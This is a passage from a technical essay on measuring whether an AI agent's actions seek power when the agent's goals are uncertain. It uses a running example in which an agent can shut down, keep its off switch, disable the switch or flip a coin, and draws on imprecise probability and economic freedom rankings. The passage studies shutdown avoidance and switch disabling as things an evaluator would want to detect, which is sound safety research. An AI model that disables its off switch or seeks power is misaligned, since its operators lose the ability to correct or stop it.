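Their remedy is to draw one sample of goals from a central prior and reuse it for all the other priors. One way to do this is importance sampling, which multiplies each payoff by the ratio of the goal's density under the prior of interest to its density under the central prior. Suppose a dead end has a reward r that is uniform between 0 and 1 under the central prior. As the sample grows, the average of r tends to 1/2. Under another prior, r² is uniform between 0 and 1, so r has density 2r. To get the score under that prior, we average 2r × r over the same sample, which tends to 2/3. This requires no new planning, which is usually the step that takes the most computation.

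Because the estimates for different priors now share a sample, their errors tend to rise and fall together, which should reduce the bias. Decadt and colleagues prove that the bias never increases as the sample grows, but they also give an example in which the estimate does not converge to the right value. The central prior must give positive density to every goal that has positive density under any other prior in the set. If it makes an important goal very rare, a few very large weights will dominate the average. Troffaes (2018), in *Imprecise Monte Carlo simulation and iterative importance sampling*, proposes an iterative method to improve accuracy. He also adds an upper estimator to the usual lower one, and together they give a confidence interval for the lower expectation.

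A contamination set avoids most of this trouble. Its lower power depends only on ε, the central score and the smallest payoff for any goal, so we need sampling only to estimate the central score, which is an ordinary average. If the goal with all rewards equal to 0 is possible, the smallest payoff is 0 and we don't need to search for it. Importance sampling would not work here, because the set includes priors that put positive probability on a single goal and so have no density.

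### Averaging the bounds

When an action has an uncertain result, averaging the stored lower and upper power of the possible next states can give the wrong answer. For example, Coin flip leads to either the state that follows Shut down or the state that follows Disable the switch. Their lower powers are 0.1 and 0.3, which average to 0.2, but the correct lower power of Coin flip is 0.5. Averaging their upper powers gives 0.8, which is also wrong.

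The mistake is to use two priors at once. Shut down scores lowest at t = 0.1, and Disable the switch scores lowest at t = 0.7. The coin toss determines which state the agent ends up in but doesn't affect the goal it already had, so the same prior must apply to both branches. The correct method is to average the payoffs for each goal first, then find the prior that gives the lowest score.

Averaging the bounds can only widen the interval, because lower expectations are superadditive. As Troffaes notes, the lower expectation of a sum is at least the sum of the lower expectations. Averaging causes no error when the same prior is the worst one for every branch. For example, if the coin chose between Shut down and Keep the switch, whose scores both rise with t, the averaged bounds of 0.25 and 0.75 would be correct.

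The right answer for Coin flip would be 0.2 if the agent received its goal only after the coin had landed, by a process that might differ between the two branches. The evaluator would then have no reason to use the same prior for both. But this would be a different model, because POWER measures how well the agent could achieve the same goal from each state.

### Whose ignorance?

The set of priors represents the evaluator's ignorance, not the agent's, which is why we average only after finding the best policy for each goal. An agent that did not know its own goal would have to choose one policy for all of them, and the maximum would move outside the expectation:

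agent knows its goal: E[max over policies of the value]

agent does not know its goal: max over policies of E[value]

The second quantity is never larger than the first, since no policy does better for a goal than the policy that is best for it. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) adapts a result of Ramachandran and Amir to show that the optimal policy for the average of all the possible reward functions achieves the second quantity.

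In the running example, the average reward of each outcome is the probability that it is the agent's goal, so an ignorant agent should head for the most probable outcome it can still reach. After Disable the switch, it can reach a, b or c, and each is its goal with probability (1 − t)/3. At t = 0.7 it therefore scores 0.1, while an agent that knows its goal scores 0.3. Under the even prior, an ignorant agent scores 1/4 after each of the four actions, because extra options don't help an agent that can't tell which one it wants and has no chance of finding out.

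Checking only the ends of the range also fails for an ignorant agent, because the maximum of several linear functions can be lowest between the ends. After Keep the switch, the agent scores t if it goes to "off" and (1 − t)/3 if it goes to a. The better choice gives 0.3 at t = 0.1 and 0.7 at t = 0.7, but only 0.25 at t = 1/4. An agent as uncertain about t as the evaluator could guarantee itself 0.25 for every t by going to "off" with probability 1/4 and to a with probability 3/4. An agent that knows its goal has lower power 0.4 in the same state.

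The literature on planning with uncertain rewards is mostly about agents that don't know the reward function. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2012) consider a system acting for a user who finds it hard to say exactly how much each outcome is worth. The system must choose a single policy knowing only that the reward function lies in some polytope. Under the maximin rule, it chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value. Regan and Boutilier prefer minimax regret. A policy's regret for a reward function is how far its value falls short of that of the best policy for that function, and the system chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

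After "Disable the switch", for example, every policy has a worst case of 0, because the user might want "off", so maximin ranks all policies equally. The goal of being off doesn't affect minimax regret, because no policy can now achieve it. The maximum regret is minimized by choosing a, b or c with probability 1/3 each.

Regan and Boutilier also have to avoid an error related to the averaging error. Maximin can be split into a separate problem for each time step, but splitting regret this way would let the imagined adversary choose new rewards at every step. They therefore require one reward function to hold throughout, much as we require one prior for every branch.

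This difference in who knows the goal also affects how hard the computation is. Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, report that finding a minimax-regret policy is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is likely to exist. Their method first lists every policy that is optimal for some possible reward function, and there may be very many. Lower power is much easier to compute. If we allow every prior over a polytope of reward functions, lower power is the smallest payoff for any function in the polytope. We can find it with one linear programme whose unknowns are the rewards and the optimal values. Upper power is harder in general, because we have to maximise over rewards and policies together. Regan and Boutilier solve a maximisation of this kind to find a policy's largest regret, using an integer programme with one binary variable for each state-action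 pair.

Real agents may fall between the two cases. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies an agent that starts out ignorant of its reward function and has a fixed chance of learning it at each step. Until it learns, its best policy balances average reward against POWER, with weights that depend on the chance of learning. If an agent in the running example had an even chance of learning its goal after disabling the switch and before committing itself to an outcome, it would score 2(1 − t)/3, which runs from 0.2 to 0.6. I think the ordinary power score is the right one for an evaluator who worries about what an agent with settled goals could do. For an assistant that is still working out what its user wants, that score exaggerates what the agent can do now, though less so if the agent can wait without losing much.

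### The cost of intervals and of differences

Planning is needed only once per goal, because standard algorithms find the optimal value of every state together. Each action's power interval then takes two optimisations, one for each end, so k actions take 2k. A power difference is the expectation of one action's payoffs minus another's, and finding its smallest value for every ordered pair of actions takes one optimisation per pair, or k² − k in all. This also gives the largest values, since the largest value of A minus B is the smallest value of B minus A with the sign reversed. Four actions therefore take 8 optimisations for the intervals and 12 for the differences, while twenty actions take 40 and 380.

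Subtracting the ends of the intervals does not always give the correct bounds on a score difference, for the same reason that we could not average the bounds. For Disable the switch minus Shut down, the payoff differences are −1, 1, 1 and 1, and the score difference ranges from −0.4 to 0.8. Subtracting the upper power of Shut down from the lower power of Disable the switch gives the correct minimum, −0.4, because both extremes occur at t = 0.7. But for Keep the switch minus Shut down, the same subtraction gives −0.3, while the true minimum is 0.1.

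We can often make fewer comparisons if we only want to find the actions that some other action beats under every prior. Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2019), in *Improving and Benchmarking of Algorithms for Decision Making with Lower Previsions*, first sort the actions by their scores under one prior in the set. An action that scores no higher than another under this prior cannot beat it under every prior, so half of the comparisons are unnecessary. Twenty actions then need at most 190 optimisations, and only 19 if one action beats all the rest under every prior. We can also stop each optimisation once we know the sign of the smallest difference in score.

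Troffaes suggests starting with the intervals, which take less computation, and using them to discard any action whose upper power is below another action's lower power. This is safe because the discarded action scores lower than the other under every prior in the set. But when Nakharutai and colleagues tested three algorithms with and without this step, it helped only one of them, and their own algorithm was the fastest without it. If the set has only a few corners, these choices matter little, because we can calculate every action's score at each corner, as we did at t = 0.1 and t = 0.7, and read all the intervals and differences from the table.

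## Deciding whether one action seeks more power than another

Whether an action seeks power depends on what else the agent could have done, so we compare it with a baseline action. Suppose the baseline is Shut down, and we want to know whether an agent gains power by keeping its switch instead. As before, the probability t of "off" ranges from 0.1 to 0.7, and a, b and c each have probability (1 − t)/3.

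### Interval dominance and unanimity

An action has *interval dominance* over another if its lower power is greater than the other's upper power. This test uses only the two intervals. A more sensitive test compares the two actions' scores under each prior separately. There is *unanimity* in favour of an action if its score is higher than the other's under every prior in the set.

Interval dominance guarantees unanimity, because no action ever scores below its lower power or above its upper power. The reverse does not hold. Keep the switch scores from 0.4 to 0.8 and Shut down from 0.1 to 0.7, so the intervals overlap and neither action has interval dominance. But under any one prior, Keep the switch leads by

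(1/3 + 2t/3) − t = (1 − t)/3

This is 0.3 at t = 0.1 and 0.1 at t = 0.7, so every prior in the set puts Keep the switch ahead.

Comparing the intervals misses this because both actions leave "off" open, so both scores rise with t. Subtracting one score from the other removes most of that variation and leaves the probability of a, the only outcome that Keep the switch adds. If t can be as low as 0.1, interval dominance holds only if t stays below 0.4. Unanimity holds for any upper limit on t below 1.

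Two options' ranges of expected value can overlap almost completely even when one option is always better. In the coin example from Troffaes, where the probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.7, one bet pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails, and another pays 4.1 on heads but loses 0.3 on tails. The expected value of the first bet runs from 1.12 to 2.8 and that of the second from 0.932 to 2.78, but the first bet is better by at least 0.02 at every probability in the range.

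A single agent choosing between two actions has the same goal whichever it chooses, so we should use unanimity to compare the actions. Interval dominance would be the right test if we were comparing two agents whose goals came from unrelated training processes. Suppose one agent keeps its switch and the other shuts down. The right prior might then be t = 0.1 for the first and t = 0.7 for the second, which would give the second agent more power.

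### Three verdicts

An action seeks *more power* than the baseline if its power difference is positive under every prior, and *less power* if the difference is negative under every prior. If the sign varies between priors, the result is *prior-dependent*. The table gives the range of the power difference for two choices of baseline.

| Action | Minus Shut down | Verdict | Minus Keep the switch | Verdict |
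|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | – | – | −0.3 to −0.1 | less power |
| Keep the switch | 0.1 to 0.3 | more power | – | – |
| Disable the switch | −0.4 to 0.8 | prior-dependent | −0.5 to 0.5 | prior-dependent |
| Coin flip | −0.2 to 0.4 | prior-dependent | −0.3 to 0.1 | prior-dependent |

In the column for Shut down, the only action that definitely seeks more power than shutting down is Keep the switch, which leaves the operators in control. Disable the switch, the action that would worry them, gets a prior-dependent verdict, although its lead over Shut down can be as large as 0.8. When the priors are unanimous, the sign of the difference is certain, but the difference may still be small and the action may not be dangerous.

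A prior-dependent verdict also does not mean that two actions seek equal power. Comparing Coin flip with either Keep the switch or Shut down gives a prior-dependent verdict. If that meant equal power, Keep the switch and Shut down would be equal too, but Keep the switch scores higher under every prior. Verdicts of more power, however, are transitive, so if A scores higher than B under every prior and B scores higher than C under every prior, then A scores higher than C under every prior.

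Maximality and E-admissibility, two standard rules for choosing with a set of priors, don't change these verdicts when there are two actions. Maximality rejects an action if another action beats it under every prior, and E-admissibility rejects an action if no prior gives it the highest score. With two actions these conditions are the same, as Troffaes notes, so the rules can differ only when there are three or more.

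### Allowing every prior

Suppose we can't justify any limits on t or anything else about the prior, so we allow every prior over goals. As we saw, one action then scores at least as high as another under every prior exactly when it does at least as well for every goal. We can restate this as a condition on what the agent can bring about, which we can check without listing any goals.

An agent that follows a fixed policy for a very long time spends some proportion of its time in each state. These proportions are a long-run outcome distribution (Turner and colleagues call it a recurrent state distribution). An agent that settles in a has a distribution with all its weight on a, and one that alternates between a and b has half its weight on each. For a far-sighted agent with reward function r, the payoff of a state is the largest average reward among the distributions available from it:

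u(r) = max over available distributions d of the sum of d(x) × r(x) over all outcomes x

Adding mixtures of the available distributions would not change this maximum, because a mixture's average reward lies between those of its components. We can therefore replace the available distributions with their convex hull, the set of all their mixtures. The support function of a convex set gives the largest value each linear function takes on that set, so the payoff u, as a function of the goal, is the support function of this hull.

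A state S has at least as much power as a state S′ under every goal prior exactly when the hull of S contains the hull of S′.

If the hull of S contains the hull of S′, an agent in S can do at least as well as an agent in S′ for every goal. This is the easy direction, and it follows by the same reasoning as Tarsney's result about lotteries.

For the other direction, suppose some distribution d in the hull of S′ lies outside the hull of S. A plane can separate a point from any closed convex set that doesn't contain it, so there is a reward function r under which d has a higher average reward than anything in the hull of S. If some of r's rewards lie outside the range from 0 to 1, we can bring them inside it by adding the same constant to every reward and then multiplying them all by a positive constant. This doesn't affect which distribution does better, because the weights in every distribution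 add up to 1. A prior that puts all its probability on the resulting reward function gives S′ more power than S.

In the running example, we can draw the hulls in a tetrahedron whose corners are the four outcomes and whose points are the distributions over them. The hull for Shut down is the single corner "off". The hull for Keep the switch is the edge from "off" to a, which contains that corner. The hull for Disable the switch is the face opposite "off", with corners a, b and c. This face doesn't contain "off" or the whole edge, so whether Disable the switch seeks more power than either of the other actions depends on the prior.

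If an action can lead to several states, we average their hulls, taking one point from each and weighting it by the probability of its state. For Coin flip, this gives all the points halfway between "off" and a point of the opposite face, which form a triangle parallel to that face and half as wide. The triangle neither contains nor is contained in the hull of any of the other three actions, so when every prior is allowed, the verdict between Coin flip and each of them is prior-dependent.

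We need the hull because comparing lists of policies would miss some cases. Suppose the agent must alternate between a and b forever in one state, but can settle permanently in either one in another state. No single choice in the second state splits the agent's time evenly, but an even mixture of the two choices does, so the second state has at least as much power under every prior. Turner and colleagues prove a version of the easy direction that would not cover this case, because it requires the larger list to contain every distribution from the smaller list that is uniquely best for some reward function.

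The same proof works for any γ between 0 and 1, not just in the limit as γ approaches 1, if we leave out the current state, as POWER does, and rescale the discounted frequencies with which policies visit states and take actions to add up to 1. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that these frequencies also form the convex hull of finitely many points, one for each deterministic policy, and that each reward function is linear on this hull.

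### Can the agent still shut down later?

If shutting down is permanent, its hull is the single point "off". This point is a corner of the space of all distributions, so it can't be a mixture of other distributions. Staying on is therefore at least as powerful as shutting down under every prior if and only if the agent can still shut down later. If it can't, shutting down has more power under a prior that puts all its weight on the goal of being off, however many other outcomes staying on allows.

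Whether one action seeks more power than another depends only on whether the agent keeps the option of shutting down. People usually count the things an agent could do if it stayed on instead. That count matters for priors that spread their probability widely, but under some priors even a thousand extra outcomes can't make up for losing the option to shut down.

The agent must also be certain to succeed if it tries to shut down later. If a later attempt had a 1% chance of failing and leaving the agent stuck in state a, shutting down now would lead by 0.01 under a prior that puts all its weight on the goal of being off. The verdict would then be prior-dependent, though no prior could give shutting down a lead larger than 0.01. Delay has a similar effect when γ is below 1. At γ = 0.99, taking eleven steps to reach "off" instead of one lowers the agent's score for the goal of being off from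 1 to about 0.90.

A more serious condition is that shutting down later must lead to the same outcome as shutting down now. Turner and colleagues discuss the video game Pac-Man, in which a ghost kills the player and a "game over" screen shows the final position. Once Pac-Man has eaten another pellet, he can no longer reach the screen he would have seen if he had died earlier. A goal that rewards only that earlier screen favours dying at once. Similarly, an agent that keeps running will change the world, and being off in the changed world is a different outcome if goals may depend on the changes. The shutdown result therefore applies only if we exclude such goals or if the agent can undo everything it does before it stops. In the running example, "keep the switch" passes the test because we described "off" as a single outcome.

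At the other extreme, the two hulls are equal, and every prior gives the two states the same power. This happens in a unichain process, where each fixed policy eventually settles into the same group of states wherever the agent starts. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) notes that the long-run frequencies in such a process don't depend on the starting point. So if γ is close enough to 1 that we can ignore the difference from the limit, no action in the process can gain or lose power for the agent.

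### Ties

If we allow every prior, Keep the switch no longer counts as seeking strictly more power than Shut down. When t = 1, the agent certainly wants to be off, and both actions score 1. The power difference (1 − t)/3 is then 0, so unanimity fails, although Shut down does not score higher under any prior.

The same problem affects every comparison if the set includes a prior that is certain the agent is indifferent between all outcomes. An indifferent agent gets the same reward in every state, so all actions have the same payoff and any two tie under that prior. If the rule required a strictly positive difference under every prior, no action would ever count as seeking more power than another.

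Walley's definition of maximality, as Troffaes reports it, avoids this. It ranks one option above another if the smallest expected difference is positive, or if the option does at least as well in every possible case (here, for every goal) and better in at least one. "Keep the switch" never does worse than "Shut down" and does better if the agent wants *a*, so Walley's definition ranks it higher. We get the same verdict if we first discard any action that ranks below another by the second condition, then apply unanimity. Troffaes prefers this two-step definition because it makes his proofs easier.

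The extra clause gives an odd result if every prior in the set rules out the same goal. Suppose all the priors assign probability 0 to goal a. Keep the switch and Shut down then have equal scores under every prior, but Walley's definition still ranks Keep the switch higher because of goal a. A better definition for power scores might require the difference to be zero or more under every prior and positive under at least one. If the set contains every prior, the two definitions agree.

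### Effective freedom

Economists have worked on the similar problem of comparing how much freedom different sets of options give someone whose preferences are not yet settled. Foster (1993), in *Notes on Effective Freedom*, considers a collection of preference orderings, any of which the person may turn out to have. One set of options offers at least as much effective freedom as another if, for each ordering, it contains an option at least as good as everything in the other set. It offers more if its best option is also strictly better for at least one ordering, even if the two sets tie for the others.

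His main example, which he retells in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (2010), is about Kamala, a film lover who judges Bollywood films by how many dance scenes and fight scenes they have. On some evenings she wants dancing and would rather avoid fights, and on others she wants the opposite. Four films, w, x, y and z, run from her favourite in a dancing mood to her favourite in a fighting mood. Her rankings in the two moods are exact opposites, so no film is better than another in both. But a choice between w and z is better in both moods than a choice between x and y, because w is her favourite in one mood and z in the other.

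This holds for every prior over her moods. Foster gives w a value of 5 when she wants dancing and z a value of 3 when she wants fights, while y is worth 0 in both moods. If p is the probability that she wants dancing, the choice between w and z is worth 5p + 3(1 − p) on average. From the other pair, she would pick x when she wants dancing, which is worth less than 5, and y when she wants fights. So w and z give her more for every p. Complete disagreement about single outcomes is therefore compatible with complete agreement about sets of outcomes.

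If Kamala might have any preference ordering, effective freedom reduces to set inclusion, so one set offers at least as much freedom as another only if it contains all of the other set's options. The inclusion condition for power is slightly easier to meet because it uses the convex hull. Someone might prefer alternating between a and b to either alone, but a reward function can't represent this preference because the average reward from alternating is never higher than the larger of the two rewards.

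Ruling out some preferences allows more comparisons. Foster uses Amartya Sen's example of three options that everyone considers great and three that everyone considers bad. Any set with a great option then offers more freedom than any set without one, even if neither set contains the other. Similarly, if we could rule out every goal that ranks "off" above a, Disable the switch would have at least as much power as Shut down under all the remaining priors, even though the agent could no longer turn itself off. But the agent's designers may be trying to produce the goals we would be ruling out.

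Foster's ranking assumes that people learn their preferences before they choose from the set, just as POWER assumes that the agent knows its goal. Sen proposed a stricter ranking, which suits people who must choose before they learn their preferences. One set ranks at least as high as another only if it has a single option that is at least as good as everything in the other set under every ordering. This ranking can't compare Kamala's two pairs of films. It also can't compare the set of three great options with itself, since none of the three is best under every ordering.

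The economist Kenneth Arrow took a different approach that is very close to the power score. He gave each possible utility function a probability and averaged the value of the best available option. Foster points out that such a comparison holds for every choice of probabilities exactly when it agrees with effective freedom, and he suggests checking it against a limited set of those choices instead. Requiring unanimity over a set of goal priors applies the same kind of check to power.

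Arrow thought that a concept of freedom with any practical meaning "must lead to a complete ordering", which would rule out verdicts that depend on the prior. But a complete ordering can hide differences that matter. If Kamala's two moods are equally likely, the film w alone is worth 0 on average (5 in one mood and −5 in the other), and so is z alone (−3 and 3). Arrow's measure ranks them as equal, even though w is much better than z in one mood and much worse in the other. If we add y to each, the pair w and y is worth 2.5 and the pair z and y only 1.5.

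Counting options also gives a verdict in every case. Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, count only the essential ones. On one reading, an option is essential in a set if it is the best option there under some possible preference. To compare two sets, they combine them and count how many of the essential options in the combined set come from each. Their own example shows that this can lead to a cycle. Suppose y, z and w are never best when x is available, but options are otherwise always essential. Then {y, z, w} beats {u, v} by three to two, {u, v} beats {x} by two to one, and {x} beats {y, z, w} by one to zero. Unanimity can't produce such a cycle, partly because it leaves some pairs unranked.

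### How much contamination a verdict survives

Most evaluators will want a set that contains more than one prior but not every possible prior. If they use a contamination set, which mixes a central prior with a fraction ε of any other prior, we can calculate how large ε can be before we can no longer conclude that one action seeks more power than another.

Suppose action A leads action B by m under the central prior, and let w be the most by which B does better than A for any single goal. Under a member of the contamination set, the power difference is (1 − ε)m plus ε times the difference under the other prior. That second difference can be as low as −w, when the other prior is certain of the goal that most favours B. So the smallest power difference is

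(1 − ε)m − εw

and A keeps its verdict of more power as long as ε is less than m/(m + w).

Consider an agent that can either shut down or stay on and settle permanently in one of k other outcomes. If it stays on, it can't shut down later. Under the central prior, the reward of each outcome is independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Staying on scores k/(k + 1), the average of the highest of k draws, and shutting down scores 1/2. The lead of staying on is therefore

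m = k/(k + 1) − 1/2 = (k − 1)/(2(k + 1))

The goal that most favours shutting down gives reward 1 to "off" and 0 to everything else, so w = 1. The limit m/(m + 1) then simplifies to

ε = (k − 1)/(3k + 1)

This is 1/7 for two outcomes, 9/31 (about 0.29) for ten, and close to 1/3 for very many. It never reaches 1/3, because staying on never scores above 1 and so its lead over shutting down is always less than 1/2. The verdict therefore fails if we allow for a one-in-three chance that the agent wants only to be off, no matter how many outcomes it could reach by staying on.

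Interval dominance has the same limit here, because the goal that gives staying on its lowest payoff also gives shutting down its highest. The two tests differ if an agent that stays on can still choose "off" later. It then has k + 1 outcomes to choose from and leads by k/(2(k + 2)). No goal makes it worse off than an agent that shuts down, so w = 0, and staying on ranks higher under the other test for every ε below 1. Interval dominance fails once ε reaches k/(3k + 4), because it compares the agent's worst payoff, 0, with the best payoff from shutting down, 1.

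| Outcomes besides "off" | "Off" out of reach: limit for both tests | "Off" still open: limit for unanimity | "Off" still open: limit for interval dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/7 | none below 1 | 1/5 |
| 3 | 1/5 | none below 1 | 3/13 |
| 10 | 9/31 | none below 1 | 5/17 |

With ten outcomes, the limits for interval dominance are about 0.290 and 0.294, so whether the agent can still shut down makes little difference under that rule. Under unanimity, whether the agent can still shut down determines whether any amount of contamination can overturn the verdict.

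Machine learning researchers use the same method to measure how far they can trust a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. *Robustness quantification* (2025) mixes more and more contamination into the classifier's probabilities until its prediction for a particular case could change. As in our calculation, the worst contaminant puts all its probability on a single possibility. Nobody has to decide which ε is correct, because we can report the limit and let readers judge whether their doubts exceed it. This partly answers the complaint that we can't justify choosing 0.1 over 0.11.

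Besides contamination, we can widen a set by including every distribution within a given distance of the central one. *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models* (2026) does this and looks for the largest distance at which the prediction stays the same. In general, the limit may have no simple formula, but *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (2026) shows that it is the point where a function that never increases first reaches zero, which can be found efficiently. For power under contamination, that function is a straight line, so we can solve for the limit directly.

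Limits for different kinds of set are not comparable. With the all-or-nothing goals of the running example and an even prior, Disable the switch leads Shut down by 0.5 and keeps its lead for any contamination below 1/3. If we instead allow every prior within a given total variation distance, the limit is half the lead, or 1/4. Both limits correspond to the same prior, with t = 1/2, where the two actions score equally. Describing that prior along with the limit is therefore useful, because readers can then judge how plausible it is.

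The worst goal may also be more extreme than any the evaluator fears. Suppose the alternative to the central prior is that training made the agent moderately prefer being off, so that no goal favours shutting down by more than w = 1/2. For ten outcomes, the limit then rises from 9/31 to 9/20. An evaluator who can defend a smaller w can tolerate more doubt about the central prior.

None of this protects against a badly chosen centre. If we again split "off" into seven states, Shut down already scores higher than Disable the switch at ε = 0.

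## Ranking actions by worst-case, best-case or regret scores

Unanimity doesn't settle whether Disable the switch gives the agent more power than Shut down, which is probably the comparison operators care about most. Some decision rules rank every pair of actions because they reduce each action to a single number. We apply four of them to the running example, where the probability t of "off" ranges from 0.1 to 0.7 and a, b and c share the remaining probability equally.

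### Four ways to get one number

*Gamma-maximin* ranks actions by lower power alone, and *Gamma-maximax* by upper power alone. (Gamma is a traditional symbol for the set of priors.) The Hurwicz rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, uses a weighted average of the two:

w × lower power + (1 − w) × upper power

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and measures how pessimistic the evaluator is. Setting w = 1 gives Gamma-maximin, and w = 0 gives Gamma-maximax.

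*Minimax regret* starts from the scores under each prior instead of the intervals. An action's regret under a prior is how far its power score falls short of the highest score that any available action has under that prior. Its maximum regret is the largest shortfall under any prior in the set, and the action with the smallest maximum regret comes first. (Regan and Boutilier's regret compares policies under one reward function. Here we compare actions under one goal prior.)

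In the example, Disable the switch scores highest for t up to 0.4, and Keep the switch scores highest from 0.4 on. The gap between Shut down and the highest-scoring action is largest at t = 0.1, where Shut down scores 0.1 and Disable the switch scores 0.9.

| Action | Lower power | Upper power | Hurwicz score | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 − 0.6w | 0.8 |
| Disable the switch | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.6w | 0.5 |
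| Keep the switch | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.4w | 0.5 |
| Coin flip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

*Coin flip* ranks first by lower power and last by upper power. Under the Hurwicz rule, the top action is *Disable the switch* when w is below 0.5, *Keep the switch* when w is between 0.5 and 0.75, and *Coin flip* when w is above 0.75. *Coin flip* also ranks first under minimax regret.

None of these rules contradicts unanimity. If action A scores higher than action B under every prior, then at the prior where A scores lowest, B scores lower still, so B's lower power is below A's. Similar arguments work for upper power and for regret. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues list this agreement with unanimity as one of the properties that Gamma-maximin shares with maximality and E-admissibility. This is why Keep the switch does better than Shut down in every column of the table. We need to examine the rankings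 that these rules add when the priors disagree.

A problem specific to minimax regret is that its ranking of two actions can depend on a third. Suppose the agent can no longer disable the switch. Coin flip then has the highest score, 0.5, for t up to 0.25, and Keep the switch has the highest score for larger t. The maximum regret of Keep the switch drops from 0.5 to 0.1, but Coin flip's drops only from 0.4 to 0.3, so their ranking reverses. A person might well care about the opportunities she gave up. But an agent that has kept its switch is in the same position whether or not it could have disabled the switch, so a measure of its power shouldn't depend on whether it had that option.

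### Two priors in one comparison

The Hurwicz rule scores Disable the switch 0.2 higher than Shut down for every weight w. Yet Shut down scores higher under every prior with t above 0.5, by as much as 0.4. The rule doesn't reflect this because it uses different priors for the two actions. Gamma-maximin, for example, compares the 0.3 that Disable the switch scores at t = 0.7 with the 0.1 that Shut down scores at t = 0.1. Interval dominance also uses two priors at once, but it leaves the actions unranked when their intervals overlap, while the Hurwicz rule still ranks them.

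In this example, the Hurwicz rule with w = 1/2 uses the same prior for every action. Each score is linear in t, so the midpoint of each interval is the score at t = 0.4. But the evaluator adopted a set of priors to avoid choosing a single value of t. For any other weight, no single prior gives all four Hurwicz scores.

Troffaes observes that Gamma-maximin and Gamma-maximax usually select a single option even under complete ignorance. This decisiveness also makes the ranking sensitive to the set's endpoints. If t can be at most 0.45, Disable the switch has lower power 0.55 and ranks ahead of Coin flip at 0.5 and Keep the switch at 0.4. If we then allow t up to 0.7, Disable the switch falls behind both. Adding a doubtful prior to the set can therefore reverse a ranking by lower power, although it is safe if we rely on unanimity.

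### Why the worst-case score favours a coin toss

Coin flip, a fair coin toss between two actions, has a lower power of 0.5, which is higher than that of either action (0.1 and 0.3). This can't happen under any single prior, because the toss would then score halfway between the two actions.

This happens because the payoffs of Shut down and Disable the switch are complementary. For each goal, one action gives the agent everything it wants and the other gives it nothing, so an even chance of each is always worth 1/2. *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (2020) describes the general pattern. If one option does well where the other does badly, an even mixture can be worth the same in every case. Mixing options to reduce this variation is called hedging. The worst-case score of an even mixture is at least the average of the two options' scores, and it can be higher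 because the prior that is worst for one option need not be worst for the other.

*Hypothetical Expected Utility* (2021) describes people who like to hedge as "ambiguity averse" and people who avoid hedging as "ambiguity loving". It notes that a strict preference for or against hedging is incompatible with maximising expected utility under a single prior. In these terms, ranking actions by lower power is ambiguity averse and ranking them by upper power is ambiguity loving. For example, Coin flip has an upper power of 0.5, which is below the 0.7 and 0.9 of the two actions it mixes.

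Coin flip never has the highest power score, because under every prior in the set, either Disable the switch or Keep the switch scores at least 0.6. Troffaes's coin example has the same pattern. One of his bets pays 2.35 whichever way the coin lands, and Gamma-maximin selects it because every other bet has a lower worst case. But at every probability in the range, some other bet has an expected value of at least 2.4. Gamma-maximax can't select an action that never scores highest, because the action with the greatest upper power has the highest score under a prior where it reaches that upper power.

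A better hedge is available if the agent can use a biased coin. Let it disable the switch with probability 0.4 and keep the switch with probability 0.6. Its score is then

0.4(1 − t) + 0.6(1/3 + 2t/3) = 0.6

for every t. The agent has raised its lower power from 0.4, the most it could get by simply disabling or keeping the switch, to 0.6, just by leaving the decision to chance. I find it hard to believe that it has gained any power by doing so. For each goal, it is at best as well off as it would have been after the better of the two actions.

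### Axioms for menus

Economists have worked out which principles a ranking of option sets must satisfy if it comes from an average over possible preferences, and which of these principles we give up if we instead take the minimum over a set of priors. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini study the average version in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, building on earlier work by David Kreps. They consider someone who must decide now which menu she will choose from at a dinner several months away. If she knew what she would feel like eating, a menu would be worth as much to her as its best dish, so a menu with two dishes could never be strictly better than each dish alone. If she strictly prefers the two-dish menu to either dish alone, she must be uncertain about her future tastes.

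In the relevant version of Dekel and colleagues' model, the value of a menu is the value of its best item, averaged over the chooser's possible future preferences. Replacing preferences with goals, and menus with the sets of long-run outcome distributions available from each state, gives the power score of a far-sighted agent. Arrow's measure of freedom has the same form, but Dekel and colleagues derive theirs from axioms.

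Menus can contain lotteries as well as definite items, because a ranking of menus of definite items may not reveal which preferences a person thinks she might have. For example, suppose there are three dishes and she always prefers to have another dish on the menu. This fits all-or-nothing preferences, where she will want exactly one of the dishes and be indifferent between the other two, but it also fits preferences without any ties. To distinguish them, suppose a menu has the first dish and an even lottery between the second and third, and we add an even lottery between the first and second. With all-or-nothing preferences, the new lottery is never better than the best option already on the menu. With preferences without ties, it may be better, since she might like the second dish best and the first nearly as much. Similarly, two goal priors can give the same ranking of all sets of definite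 outcomes but different rankings of actions with uncertain results.

One of the axioms, Monotonicity, is that a larger menu is never worse. Dekel and colleagues drop it for most of their analysis because people sometimes want to avoid temptation or find long menus tiring. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) replaces it with a weaker axiom called Conservatism. Additional options never make the best option worse, so the power score satisfies Monotonicity under every prior, and therefore lower and upper power do too.

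The axiom that separates an average from a worst case is Independence. To mix two menus, the person picks an item from each, and then a chance device decides which of the two she gets. Independence requires that if one menu is better than another, it remains better after we mix both with the same third menu in the same proportions. (In a later corrigendum with Todd Sarver, Dekel, Lipman and colleagues showed that the average version also needs a stronger continuity axiom than the one they had first used.)

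Ranking actions by their power under any single prior satisfies Independence, because the best pick from a mixture of two menus is the best pick from each. Ranking by lower power violates it. Disable the switch has lower power 0.3 and Shut down has 0.1, so Disable the switch ranks higher. Mixing each of them half and half with Disable the switch reverses the order, because Disable the switch mixed with itself still has lower power 0.3, while Shut down mixed with Disable the switch is Coin flip, which has 0.5.

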